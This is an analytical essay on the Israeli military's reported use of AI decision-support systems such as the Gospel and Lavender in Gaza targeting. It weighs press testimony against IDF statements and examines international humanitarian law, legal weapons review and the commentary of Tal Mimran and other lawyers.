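# Tal Mimran and co-authors on the Israeli military's use of AI in targeting

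## The reported targeting systems and the rules of war that apply

*Beyond the Headlines* is an article on the Israeli military's use of artificial intelligence (AI). Four writers on international law, Tal Mimran, Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco, published it on 2 February 2024 on Articles of War, the site of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. Press reports had claimed that an Israeli system, the Gospel, helped turn targeting into a "mass assassination factory". The four writers replied that the Gospel only supports decisions that commanders make.

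The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in an operation in 2021. The system deals with physical objects such as buildings. A second system, Lavender, deals with people and became publicly known in April 2024, two months after the article was published. Most of what outsiders know about either system comes from the IDF itself and from Israeli intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously to journalists.

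### The +972 Magazine reports

The phrase comes from *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. It was published on 30 November 2023, eight weeks into the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October. Abraham drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and on Palestinian testimony, casualty data and official statements. The phrase came from a former intelligence officer, who said that quantity mattered more than quality and that a person still looked over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Even the harshest description of the targeting therefore included a human check, though a thin one.

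According to the sources, the Gospel works through more data than tens of thousands of officers could process and recommends, among other things, attacks on the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Senior Hamas figures go into tunnels when fighting starts, so the homes the system makes it possible to find mostly belong to junior members. The sources said that no military activity took place in most of these homes. A security official who had worked on earlier operations recalled that the military did not regularly mark junior members' homes as targets at that time. Each target file gave the number of civilians likely to die, and an order such as "Collateral Damage 5" allowed officers to act on every file with a figure of five or less.

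The speed of targeting is well attested, largely by the IDF itself. Its spokesperson said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In 2021 it attacked 1,500 targets in 11 days, about 136 a day, and in 2014 it attacked somewhat over 100 a day for 51 days. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the military had once created 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine" produced 100 in a day. A later investigation that ran in the NZ Herald cites two people who said the Gospel refilled a target bank that had run low.

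It is much less clear how much the software contributed to the death toll. Abraham named three causes: wider permission to bomb non-military targets, looser limits on expected civilian deaths, and the AI system. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets the IDF bombed were what it calls "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such strikes in earlier operations said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Commanders could have adopted that policy without AI.

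Abraham (2024) went further in *‘Lavender’*, published on 3 April, drawing on six intelligence officers who had served in the current war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. The AI Incident Database (2024), a public register of harms linked to AI, reprints most of the text, including details that matter because the well-known figures are easy to misread.

On this account, Lavender used data about known militants to learn which characteristics they shared. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that 37,000 people was the peak and that the total changed with the threshold. When targets ran short, officers attacked at a lower threshold. When they defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the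 system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

The error rate of about 10% comes from a check around two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. At that error rate, some 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked. The true number could well be higher, since the sample is a poor guide to the error rate after someone lowers the threshold for marking people. The standard for a correct match is also questionable. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

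The 20-second figure comes only from B., who said he spent about that long on each target, dozens of times a day, checking that the person was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. Other sources agreed that this was the only check before the military bombed a junior suspect's house. But B. also said that permission to bomb remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage", so the 20 seconds covered only the identification of the person.

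Other software identified when to attack. One program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted a targeting officer when they entered the family home, usually at night. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

The sources disagree about how many civilian deaths were permitted per junior militant. One said up to 20, another said up to 15, and B. remembered a limit of 15 that fell to five and then rose again. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, but A., who served in a target operation room, said the permissive limit on civilian deaths was the policy for most of his service.

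These differences look more like memories of different desks and weeks than a rehearsed story, and some of the witnesses described their own part in the killing, which people do not usually invent. Six such accounts are good evidence that the practice existed somewhere in the system, but poor evidence of how common it was. Nobody can work out from them how many of the 37,000 people received a 20-second check, how many strikes followed, or how often someone further along stopped one. Readers also cannot verify a witness's rank or access. The IDF made that objection in September 2026 to *NAZA*, a documentary built on anonymous testimony, saying that nobody could verify whether the speakers had even served. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without full access to the systems, which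 the IDF would have to grant.

### The IDF's account

Abraham had shared the Lavender testimony with the Guardian, and in its reply to that newspaper in April 2024 the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. Lavender, it said, was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people whom the military may attack. A fuller statement followed on 18 June 2024, which the IDF (2024) last updated on 19 October 2026. It sets out this path for a target:

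1. The Gospel combines data from many sources and suggests that an analyst look at a particular object, such as a building, because a military link is more likely there. For people, the analyst can consult Lavender, which connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups.
2. The analyst examines the sources behind the suggestion, adds others where they are relevant, and decides whether the object or person meets the legal definition of a target. Neither a suggestion from the Gospel nor a person's presence in Lavender is enough on its own.
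3. An authorised intelligence officer approves the analyst's identification, or does not.
4. Planners work out whether, how and when to strike, with operational, legal, policy and humanitarian advice.
5. An operational commander decides. Before the strike goes ahead, IDF procedures also require feasible steps to protect civilians and an assessment of the expected civilian harm in that particular strike.

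The IDF's statement describes its rules, but gives no figures for how long analysts spend on a suggestion, how many they reject, or how often a commander refuses a target. It therefore can't refute an officer who says he skipped a required step. It is some evidence against another part of Abraham's report, which says the army itself authorised officers to skip the examination, because that is a claim about the rules. That evidence is limited, however, because the IDF writes in the present tense of regulations "in force", while the reported authorisation dates from October 2023.

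### Where the two accounts contradict each other

| Point in dispute | Abraham's sources | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores residents and marks suspected militants | Organises existing intelligence in a database |
| Force of its output | Officers had to treat a mark essentially as an order | Presence in the database cannot alone make someone a target |
| Check on a junior suspect | Whether the person is male | An analyst's independent examination, then an officer's approval |
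| Who authorises strikes | One intelligence source personally authorised the bombing of "hundreds" of homes | Operational commanders, never intelligence analysts |
| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant, with no case-by-case weighing | An individual assessment for every strike |
| Attacks on homes | Systematic, and the first option | No policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

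Some of these gaps are narrower than they look. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied having a policy of killing people in their homes on a certain scale, which leaves open whether officers preferred to strike people at home. In January 2025, the IDF acknowledged that its regulations may require higher-level approval when estimated civilian deaths pass set thresholds, though it said commanders must always weigh the individual strike. Both sides therefore describe numerical limits, but they disagree about whether an estimate below the limit amounted to permission to strike.

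The IDF's position is weakest on the first row. Abraham obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The colonel described a tool that learns from lists of known militants, ranks other people by their resemblance to them, and applies a threshold. He said the military had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads, and stressed that people make the final decisions. Because he was an officer speaking to an audience, the usual doubts about anonymous witnesses do not apply. His account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses any system to predict who is a militant, unless the tool had gone out of use by 2024 or the IDF distinguishes ranking people from predicting what they are. The IDF did not mention the lecture in its reply to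 the Guardian.

The military's better argument is that intelligence officers may see only part of the targeting process. The film *NAZA* relies on 24 anonymous insiders, and in a rebuttal reported in The American Israelite's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* (2026), the military said that such people usually know only the "limited, initial stages" of the process. A military official quoted by i24NEWS (2026) counted seven stages and placed all the film's interviewees in the first. If the same were true of Abraham's sources, their testimony would not cover planning or command. It is probably not true of all of them, because one claims to have authorised strikes and two served in target operation rooms.

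+972 Magazine's argument has shifted towards the quality of human approval. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinionated analysis from 30 November, Ben Daniel (2026) accepts that a person signs off on each strike but argues that this means little when there are thousands of targets and approval takes seconds. By this argument, the existence of the five steps does not show that human review is adequate.

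### The targeting cycle and three rules of war

The IDF's steps resemble the targeting cycle that other Western militaries use. United States doctrine divides the cycle into six phases: commanders set objectives; staff develop and prioritise targets; staff match weapons to targets; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result, which informs the next cycle. The Gospel and Lavender are used in the second phase, target development. What the anonymous officers said about checking identities also concerns that phase. The choice of bomb and the final decision come later.

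International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, applies throughout. Its rules on attacks are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty Israel has not joined. But the three rules that matter most here bind every state as customary law, and the IDF says it follows them.

In a hypothetical case, twelve civilians live in a four-storey block of flats in Gaza City. The Gospel suggests the building to an analyst as a target because phone intercepts and aerial images connect its basement with a Hamas rocket unit.

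The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A building becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. An apartment block with rockets in the basement would meet that test. If the unit using the block moved out last month and has no plans to return, the block is a civilian home, even if the targeting system found a strong pattern in the data. The system's suggestion is therefore only a reason for the analyst to investigate.

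The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. Here the staff would check how old the intercepts are, look for a second source and perhaps watch the entrance with a drone. If the rockets are there, the duty also covers the choice of weapon and timing and, where circumstances permit, warning the residents. If the rockets are gone before the aircraft arrives, the commander must call off the attack.

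Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The law sets no numerical limit. Twelve civilian deaths might not be excessive if the basement is about to supply a large barrage, but they would be if it holds only a few old rifles. As the IDF stresses, the test depends on what the commander knew before the strike, not on how many people died. This protects a commander who made a reasonable mistake, but it also makes precautions more important, since the commander knows only what the staff took the trouble to find out.

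If the basement were empty and the target were instead a junior Hamas fighter asleep in a third-floor flat, with the same twelve civilians around him, the hard question would be whether killing one low-ranking man could justify the expected deaths of his family and neighbours. A member of an organised armed group is a lawful target even at home, so the strike would satisfy distinction if the identification were right. But the identification could be wrong because a militant had given his phone to his brother, which B. described as the most common kind of mistake. The man in the flat would then be a civilian, and killing him would bring no military advantage. A commander could weigh the strike honestly and still start from a false figure that someone had entered several phases earlier. Whether anyone broke the law would then depend largely on precautions, including whether the staff had done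 everything feasible to find out who was holding the phone.

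## What Mimran and his co-authors argued, and how Mimran applied it to Lavender

*Beyond the Headlines* is mostly about how the law classifies the Gospel and whether Israel should check the legality of such a system before anyone uses it. The rules on attacks apply later, to what a commander does before a particular strike.

### The four authors

In February 2024 Tal Mimran was an associate professor at Zefat Academic College and taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Gal Dahan was a master's student in law. Magda Pacholska was a postdoctoral fellow at the Asser Institute of the University of Amsterdam, working on a project about designing law and ethics into military AI. Lena Trabucco was a visiting scholar at the US Naval War College's centre for international law.

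Mimran had also worked in the targeting process. He had represented Israel before UN human rights bodies as a legal adviser in the Justice Ministry, and as a reservist he had been an operational legal adviser to the head of the IDF's Southern Command. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), he worked for the government on targeting during earlier military operations. In *Targeting Tomorrow*, a 2024 article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications and intelligence, he said he had taken part in the deliberations where experts weigh a proposed target. He can therefore explain how the process is meant to run, and probably how it ran when he was there. But he is also defending a process he took part in, and this experience does not make him a witness to how officers used Lavender in October 2023.

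### The argument of February 2024

The four authors thought that talk of a "mass assassination factory" came from misunderstanding how militaries work and what AI can do. To correct this, they described the IDF's systems. Fire Factory calculates how much ammunition is needed, proposes a timetable, and ranks and allocates targets, partly from data on targets that commanders approved in the past. Legion-X, made by the Israeli company Elbit, lets users control several unmanned vehicles at once. Iron Dome and David's Sling are missile defences. A border surveillance system analyses video to identify people, vehicles and weapons, and the authors admit that the attack of 7 October raised "red flags" about it.

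They count only Iron Dome and David's Sling as autonomous weapons and call the other systems "simply not weapons". That is too sweeping, because their survey includes the Spike LR II, a guided missile that uses AI to stay locked on its target. It is a fair description of the Gospel, though, and the legal argument is mainly about the Gospel:

1. A weapon is an offensive capability that can injure or kill people or damage objects. The Gospel only produces recommendations, so it is not a weapon, and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons do not cover it.
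2. The Gospel does not make decisions either. Commanders may disregard its recommendations, and a commander must authorise every target.
3. "Means of warfare" is a broader term than "weapon". It includes equipment, systems and platforms that facilitate military operations, such as a surveillance system that can collect information about potential targets. The Gospel is therefore a means of warfare.
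4. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. As a new means of warfare, the Gospel ought to undergo such a review.
5. Article 36 refers to any rule of international law that applies to the state, so the review should in principle cover human rights law as well as IHL. The authors note that Israel and the United States are hesitant about applying both in wartime.

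This takes the Gospel out of the debate about "killer robots", as the IDF would want, but it also means the system should undergo a check that the IDF has never said it passed.

The third step matters most to the argument, and it is open to challenge. Taken literally, the authors' definition would cover a fuel truck, and states have not settled what "means of warfare" includes. Klonowska (2022), a researcher on the same Asser project as Pacholska, quotes the Netherlands and Switzerland saying in 2017 that what counts as a means of warfare, apart from weapons, was "up for debate". She also quotes Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out reviews for the British armed forces, who defined the term more narrowly as equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. The law professor Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36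 Legal Review*, adopts McClelland's definition and still concludes that the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? are means of warfare, because they help people to identify enemy forces and structures. Buchan excludes software for mapping terrain or navigating an aircraft. The authors' conclusion about the Gospel can therefore be reached without their broad definition.

Klonowska proposes four tests for equipment that is not a weapon. She asks whether it could lead to breaches of the law, whether it is integral to critical decisions such as targeting, whether it turns information into something a soldier can act on, and whether the military intends it for use in hostilities. Target recognition software would pass the third test, but a camera that only displays video would fail it. She adds that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can make a tool integral to a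 decision even if the tool makes no decisions itself.

In the Lieber Institute article, Mimran and his co-authors stress that commanders are free to ignore the Gospel, but also say that automation bias is hard to avoid, especially in heavy fighting, and that the speed and volume of decisions strain human capacity. These problems make a commander's freedom to refuse less reassuring and strengthen the case for a legal review. They suggest addressing the bias when training troops to use such tools.

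They also concede that there are valid questions about whether anyone can explain the system's output, "especially in generating human targets", and that a system nobody can explain is likely to impede investigations into alleged breaches of IHL. They call accountability for battlefield mistakes "virtually nonexistent", with or without advanced technology. This undercuts another part of the article, which gives accountability as one of three reasons for keeping a person in the process. If commanders hardly ever answer for mistakes, having a commander make the final decision does little for accountability.

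### Does Israel have to review the Gospel?

Mimran and his co-authors write that Israel "ought" to review the system, not that it "must", because Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I. It is also doubtful that Article 36 of the protocol has become customary law, which would bind Israel even though it hasn't joined. They also cite General Comment 36 by the Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which Israel is a party. The committee considers that protecting the right to life calls for legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but a general comment is a suggested interpretation and does not bind states.

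Buchan's figures show why Article 36's customary status is doubtful. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to carry out reviews. Israel and the United States are the only known examples outside the treaty, and the United States says it carries out reviews as a matter of policy and does not regard Article 36 as customary law.

Buchan finds a firmer basis for this duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which Israel has joined. That article obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL, and in his view they cannot do so without checking new means of warfare before fielding them. This duty would be narrower than Article 36, since it covers only IHL and does not extend to study and development. The February article does not use this argument. If this argument is right, the article could have described these checks as something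 Israel "must" do, rather than something it "ought" to do.

Speaking for Israel at a UN meeting in Geneva, Yaron (2016) said in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that binding IDF directives require a legal review of every new weapon. A military lawyer conducts the review before the project's formal approval, with advice from operational, technological and health experts. The lawyer asks whether forces can use the weapon discriminately, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty or customary rule specifically prohibits or restricts it. If the lawyer finds the weapon lawful only under certain restrictions, these must go into the operational directives for its use. Yaron said that Article 36 does not bind Israel, but called such reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare.

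The procedure she described is for weapons, and she did not mention software that supports decisions. Her three questions would also be a poor test of the Gospel, because it injures nobody directly and almost any tool could pass the first question if an analyst is free to reject its suggestions. The reviewer also does not have to foresee "misapplication", so if the IDF classed a 20-second check as misuse of Lavender, the review would not have to consider it.

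*Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), recounts that the association wrote to the military's chief lawyer in December 2023, asking for an urgent examination of the Gospel and of any biases that could lead to wrong targets. On 29 February 2024 the Military Advocate General's Corps replied that the use of the system was "fully consistent" with Israeli and international law. The Corps published no reasons for this conclusion, and its reply leaves open whether anyone carried out a formal review. States usually keep their reviews secret, as Buchan notes, so the lack of a published one is not evidence that none took place. ACRI was not satisfied with the reply, and in April it asked the Attorney General to set up an independent investigation.

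Even a willing reviewer would find such a system hard to assess. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja point out that a reviewer has to foresee a system's effects in normal use, which is hard when nobody can explain its outputs and developers keep changing it. They want states to focus more on what a system does and which rules govern that function, and less on whether it counts as a "means". Buchan would require a new review after a material change to the system or to the state's obligations under international law. Abraham's sources say that officers lowered Lavender's threshold, which increased the number of people it marked. The software itself may not have changed, in which case a review that examined only the code would miss the increase.

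### Two factual problems in the article

The February article states that the Gospel generated 200 target options during Iron Swords, Israel's name for the war that began in October 2023. In April Mimran and Dahan repeated the sentence almost word for word but attributed the 200 targets to the May 2021 operation. The 2021 operation is much more likely. Mimran told AFCEA that the Gospel provides around 200 targets in a week to ten days, which roughly fits the 11 days of fighting in 2021. The IDF had attacked 15,000 targets by day 35 of Iron Swords, so a total of 200 would make the Gospel a very minor tool in that war.

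His comparisons with human work also vary. In the article, numerous analysts need several weeks to do what the system does in seconds. In the AFCEA interview, 20 to 30 officers need about 300 days to produce 200 targets, while OPB reports him saying that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 in that time. The system is far faster in all three versions, but none is precise enough to show by how much.

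The sources also disagree about what the Gospel identifies. The article mentions "human targets" after discussing the Gospel, and in OPB's account of Mimran's explanation, the system recommends anything from individual fighters to rocket launchers and command posts. The IDF says that the Gospel points analysts to physical objects. The article probably treats two systems as one. In its passage on the Gospel, it cites the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200 on a tool that found leaders of Hamas missile units in 2021, then credits "this same tool" with the 200 targets. That sounds like the tool for ranking people that a commander of the centre described in his 2023 lecture. If so, the authors were already describing Lavender, or something close to it, two months before the public heard the name. A legal reviewer would need to know which system was which, because mistaking one building for another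 is a different kind of error from mistaking a civilian for a fighter.

### From early doubts to the target room

Mimran had been more critical of the IDF a year earlier. In the Lieber Institute's *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* (2023), he and Lior Weinstein, then a master's student, called officers' statements to the press about the military's AI tools "premature" and wrote that the IDF seemed to be using trial and error on the battlefield. They asked how anyone could justify trusting a conclusion that nobody can explain when lives are at stake, and who would answer for an attack that significantly harmed civilians. They also warned that Israel's openness would invite its enemies to use such tools in return. They did praise the IDF's apparent wish to complement human decisions rather than replace them. That July, Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported Mimran's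 warning that mistakes by such systems could harm entire families.

After the war began, Mimran also argued that AI could protect civilians. He told AFCEA that in earlier rounds of fighting the military used up its best targets in the first three or four weeks and then settled for weaker intelligence, and that he had seen lower-quality targets lead to violations of IHL. With the Gospel, he said, the first target and the 200th are of essentially the same quality. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the military holding its standard steady. If Abraham's sources are right, the military lowered Lavender's threshold and so settled for weaker intelligence again. In the same interview, Mimran said officers could come to rely too heavily on the system because they have to explain their decisions only when they depart from its advice.

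Mimran and Dahan responded to the Lavender report within three weeks, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, published on the law blog Opinio Juris on 20 April 2024. They repeated its claims about the 20-second check and the 10% error rate, and wrote, "If accurate, this is alarming." But they held that Abraham had described only a very preliminary step. An intelligence officer's decision then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise the proposed target and sometimes reject it. On this view, Lavender is part of intelligence gathering, and people verify its suggestions later.

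This answers the report only if every suspect marked by Lavender, including the junior ones, went through a target room and the people there checked again who the person was. A lawyer who receives a file naming a Hamas fighter can judge whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive without discovering that the name is wrong. Mimran and Dahan write that the later stages verify the facts, but they rely on the IDF's "formal" stance for this and give no figures for rejected targets. Abraham's sources contradict them on the junior suspects, and two of those sources had served in target operation rooms. Mimran's experience makes it credible that such rooms exist and reject some targets, but it does not establish what happened to thousands of names in the first weeks of this war.

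Mimran and Dahan's recommendation suggests that they saw the danger. They wanted a second authority in the chain of command to approve each target separately, and legal advisers and other experts to examine it in the target room, "without exceptions". Two months earlier the IDF had told the civil rights association that at least one other party separately approves every recommendation from the Gospel. Mimran and Dahan were in effect asking the military to follow its stated procedure and apply it to every system.

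They also sketched a legal review in three stages. The reviewer first looks for a treaty or customary rule against the means of warfare under review, and they found none against military AI. The reviewer then considers general prohibitions, such as those protecting the environment, and finally the Martens clause, an old provision that refers to "the principles of humanity" and the public conscience where specific rules are lacking. At the second stage they approved the Gospel and Fire Factory in a single sentence, reasoning that these systems merely support decisions. By that reasoning any decision-support system would pass, however often it was wrong. Klonowska gives the example of facial recognition software that tends to misidentify certain women. A person still makes the final decision, but the software's errors may lead that person to decide unlawfully.

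Mimran and Dahan wrote that there is no legal justification for letting AI target individuals without human involvement, because the IHL standard for conduct is that of a reasonable commander, who is a human being. This is stricter than the position of the Israeli government, which maintained in a 2024 submission to the UN on autonomous weapons that international law does not require "human control" over the use of weapons.

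### The 2026 article

Mimran returned to the subject as sole author in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, published in the Winter 2026 issue of JUSTICE, the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers. He still insists on a human in the decision loop and on legal review, and still regards the Gospel as a means of warfare. He repeats the point about the reasonable commander and the warnings about automation bias and unexplainable output. He also writes that there is "room for prudence", a phrase that appears in all four pieces.

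He treats the IDF differently in the new article. He now describes Lavender in the military's own words, as a "general-purpose database", and although a footnote cites Abraham's report, he leaves out the 20-second reviews and 10% error rate it described. He relies on the Intelligence Directorate's standard procedure, which the IDF had outlined in June 2024, and several times offers the military's practice as a model. He presents the second approval that he and Dahan had recommended in 2024 as an existing rule. It may well be one, but Abraham's sources said officers had permission to skip the examination, and he gives no evidence of how often they followed the procedure.

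The demand for review has also softened. In 2023 Mimran and Weinstein wrote that the IDF's tools "require" a legal review, and in both 2024 articles such tools "ought" to have one. In the 2026 article, Fire Factory and the Gospel "invite" review. Mimran and Dahan had put Lavender on their list of systems to review, but it is not among those named for review in 2026. The changes in wording are small, and the legal obstacles could explain them, but those obstacles don't explain Lavender's omission, since they apply equally to the Gospel.

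In the 2026 article, Mimran is harsher on Israel than the record supports when he writes that the United States, "unlike Israel", has adopted review procedures without joining the Protocol. His footnote cites an article from 2002, long before Yaron described Israel's procedure in Geneva. The IDF's *Publications* page lists her statement among the country's legal positions, and Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher writing in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), says that Israel conducts reviews functionally similar to those under Article 36. Mimran may have meant that Israel does not review decision-support systems, which would be a fairer complaint. But the American example would not support it, because according to Buchan the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. If the Gospel is a means of warfare and not a weapon, as Mimran has argued since 2024, the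 American procedure would not require a review of it either.

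## Where other lawyers agree and disagree

Mimran's main proposal is legal review, but most other lawyers who wrote about the Gospel and Lavender in early 2024 worried more about precautions, according to Klonowska's survey of their commentaries, *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Lieber Institute, 2024). Some asked whether officers had done what the law requires, whatever tools they used, while others asked whether the tools made this harder. The IDF had not disclosed how long it took to review a target, so commentators could interpret the reported 20 seconds in very different ways.

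### The argument that the systems help

In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at West Point and the University of Reading, defends the systems. He argues that a military like the IDF collects more intelligence than its analysts can sort through, and that some targeting errors happen because people overlook a relevant report or send it to the wrong place. Software that gathers the records on a building or person shows analysts more of the relevant evidence and gives them more time to weigh it.

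In the earlier block of flats example, the most important record might be a drone image of the rocket unit moving out. An analyst searching by hand could miss it, and a strike on the empty basement could kill twelve people. Schmitt also expects the software to update information faster than people can, so analysts are less likely to rely on outdated data. If the rockets are still there, knowing which part of the building holds them may let planners choose a weapon that spares the rest.

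He adds that it is "at least arguable" that failing to use such systems would sometimes breach the duty of precautions. Some support for this comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal. The committee, quoted by Wolf (2025) in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, held that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. An army that has a good search tool but doesn't use it has probably not done everything feasible. But a duty to consult the tool does not permit anyone to act on its suggestion alone.

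Schmitt defends the 20-second review of Lavender's output by saying that it is "but one step" in the process and that officers can verify some targets, such as a rocket launcher, very quickly. He says that verifying a suspected fighter who is not in a firefight requires far more effort. A junior suspect asleep at home is one of these harder cases, so Schmitt's defence works only if most of the checking happens in the later steps.

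Schmitt says he has "no first-hand, on-the-ground knowledge" of how the IDF uses either system. He relies on press reports, explanations of how the systems work, conversations with targeting experts and his own experience, and he discusses the systems in the abstract. He is less cautious in describing Lavender, which he calls a smart database that neither suggests "kill lists" nor predicts anything. That description is hard to reconcile with the colonel's 2023 lecture about a tool that ranks people.

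The best reply to Schmitt starts from that difference. Asking a database for everything about a man leaves an analyst who already suspects him better informed, but an analyst who receives the man's name with a high score starts from a conclusion and may see mainly the records that produced it. Schmitt accepts that the systems narrow what reaches the analyst, but he thinks they remove what is apparently irrelevant. But evidence that someone is a civilian is often dull, such as years of regular shifts at a bakery, and software built to find links to militants could easily discard it.

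He concedes that the benefit depends on the accuracy of the output, and he finds reports of analysts accepting it without further assessment "especially troubling". Mimran takes a similar view in his 2026 article in JUSTICE, where he writes that until empirical data show otherwise, nobody can dismiss the possibility that AI will prove a powerful tool for upholding IHL. It is fair to leave that possibility open, but it is a weak reason to trust a particular system, since the military holds the data that could show otherwise.

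### The argument that there was no time to verify

In *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024), Bo and Dorsey argue that the reported pace of targeting left little room for the judgment that precautions require. They quote an Israeli source who said there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Under such pressure, people tend to trust the machine. They also tend to act even when waiting would be better, which psychologists call action bias. Bo and Dorsey think decisions at this speed would be a concern with or without AI.

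They take the reported 90% accuracy to mean that the military knew in advance that one in ten people or objects would not be a lawful target. If the figure is right, this is true of the list of names, but it is true of the attacks only if no later check removed the mistakes. In a longer article, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use the IDF as a case study and argue that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally.

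Wolf, a researcher at the University of Queensland, makes the objection more precise by dividing the work into stages and asking what a military could do at each to avoid attacking a civilian. He uses Abraham's account of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming it is true.

| Stage | What reportedly happened | How a civilian could become a target |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Officers treated Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives as a class of lawful targets | They define "operative" so broadly that it covers civil defence workers |
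| Classification: method | Software scored residents and an officer approved the result | The method makes more mistakes than slower work by people |
| Classification: features and threshold | The software looked for traits that known militants shared, and officers chose a cut-off score | A civilian shares those traits, or officers lower the cut-off |
| Classification: the decision | An officer checked that the person was male | The mistake concerns a man, so the officer does not notice it |
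| Identification and location | "Where's Daddy?" reported that the person had come home | The software follows something other than the person, such as a phone that has changed hands |

Lavender reportedly played no part in the first stage, since people decided which groups were lawful targets. Its main risk comes from the features it uses to identify members of those groups. Membership of an armed group makes a man a lawful target, but sensors can't detect membership, so the software uses what Wolf calls proxy features. A uniform is a strong proxy because few civilians wear one. The press reports mention weaker ones, such as changing phones every few months, belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or moving house often, which ordinary families also do in a war that has displaced most of Gaza's people.

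Weak proxies become more useful in combination, but someone then has to decide how closely a person must match them to be marked as a militant. Wolf imagines a case in which 99% of the people who show every feature are militants, but only half of all militants show every feature. If there were 30,000 militants, the strictest threshold would mark 15,000 of them and about 150 civilians. If a lower threshold caught 27,000 militants but was right only 90% of the time, it would also mark 3,000 civilians. Almost one in five of the roughly 15,000 people added would be a civilian, compared with one in ten on the whole list. The error rate among the people whom officers add when they run short of targets can therefore be much higher than the average.

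The reported check on the target's sex would do little about this, because it catches a mistake only when the software has marked a woman. It misses a civilian man who resembles a militant in the data. Wolf describes a better check, in which an officer looks at some of the underlying data and judges whether the result looks right. How well that works depends on the officer's time, training and working hours, and on whether the officer can understand the system.

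Errors in locating people add to errors in classifying them. If Lavender were right about nine people in ten, and the tracking software found the right person nine times in ten, only about 81 of every 100 strikes would find a militant, assuming the two kinds of error were unrelated.

None of this automatically makes an attack unlawful, because the duty requires only feasible precautions. Wolf reads this as weighing the civilians a precaution would spare against its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. Halving an error rate of 20 percent would spare ten of every hundred people on the list from being wrongly marked, while halving a rate of 1 percent would spare one in every two hundred. A commander might have to accept a long delay in the first case but not in the second.

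By this test the reported use of Lavender looks hard to defend. An error rate of one in ten is high, and spending a few more minutes checking a low-ranking man asleep at home would usually do little to hinder the military. The army did measure the error rate, which is the precaution Wolf puts first, but on Abraham's account it then used the result to justify checking less. A military could answer that thousands of extra minutes add up in the first weeks of a war. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that kind of excuse where a party has deliberately shortened the time available for verification. This seems right where the military chose to rush, but it is less convincing when the target is a launcher whose rockets are already in the air.

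### Can later reviewers find the mistake?

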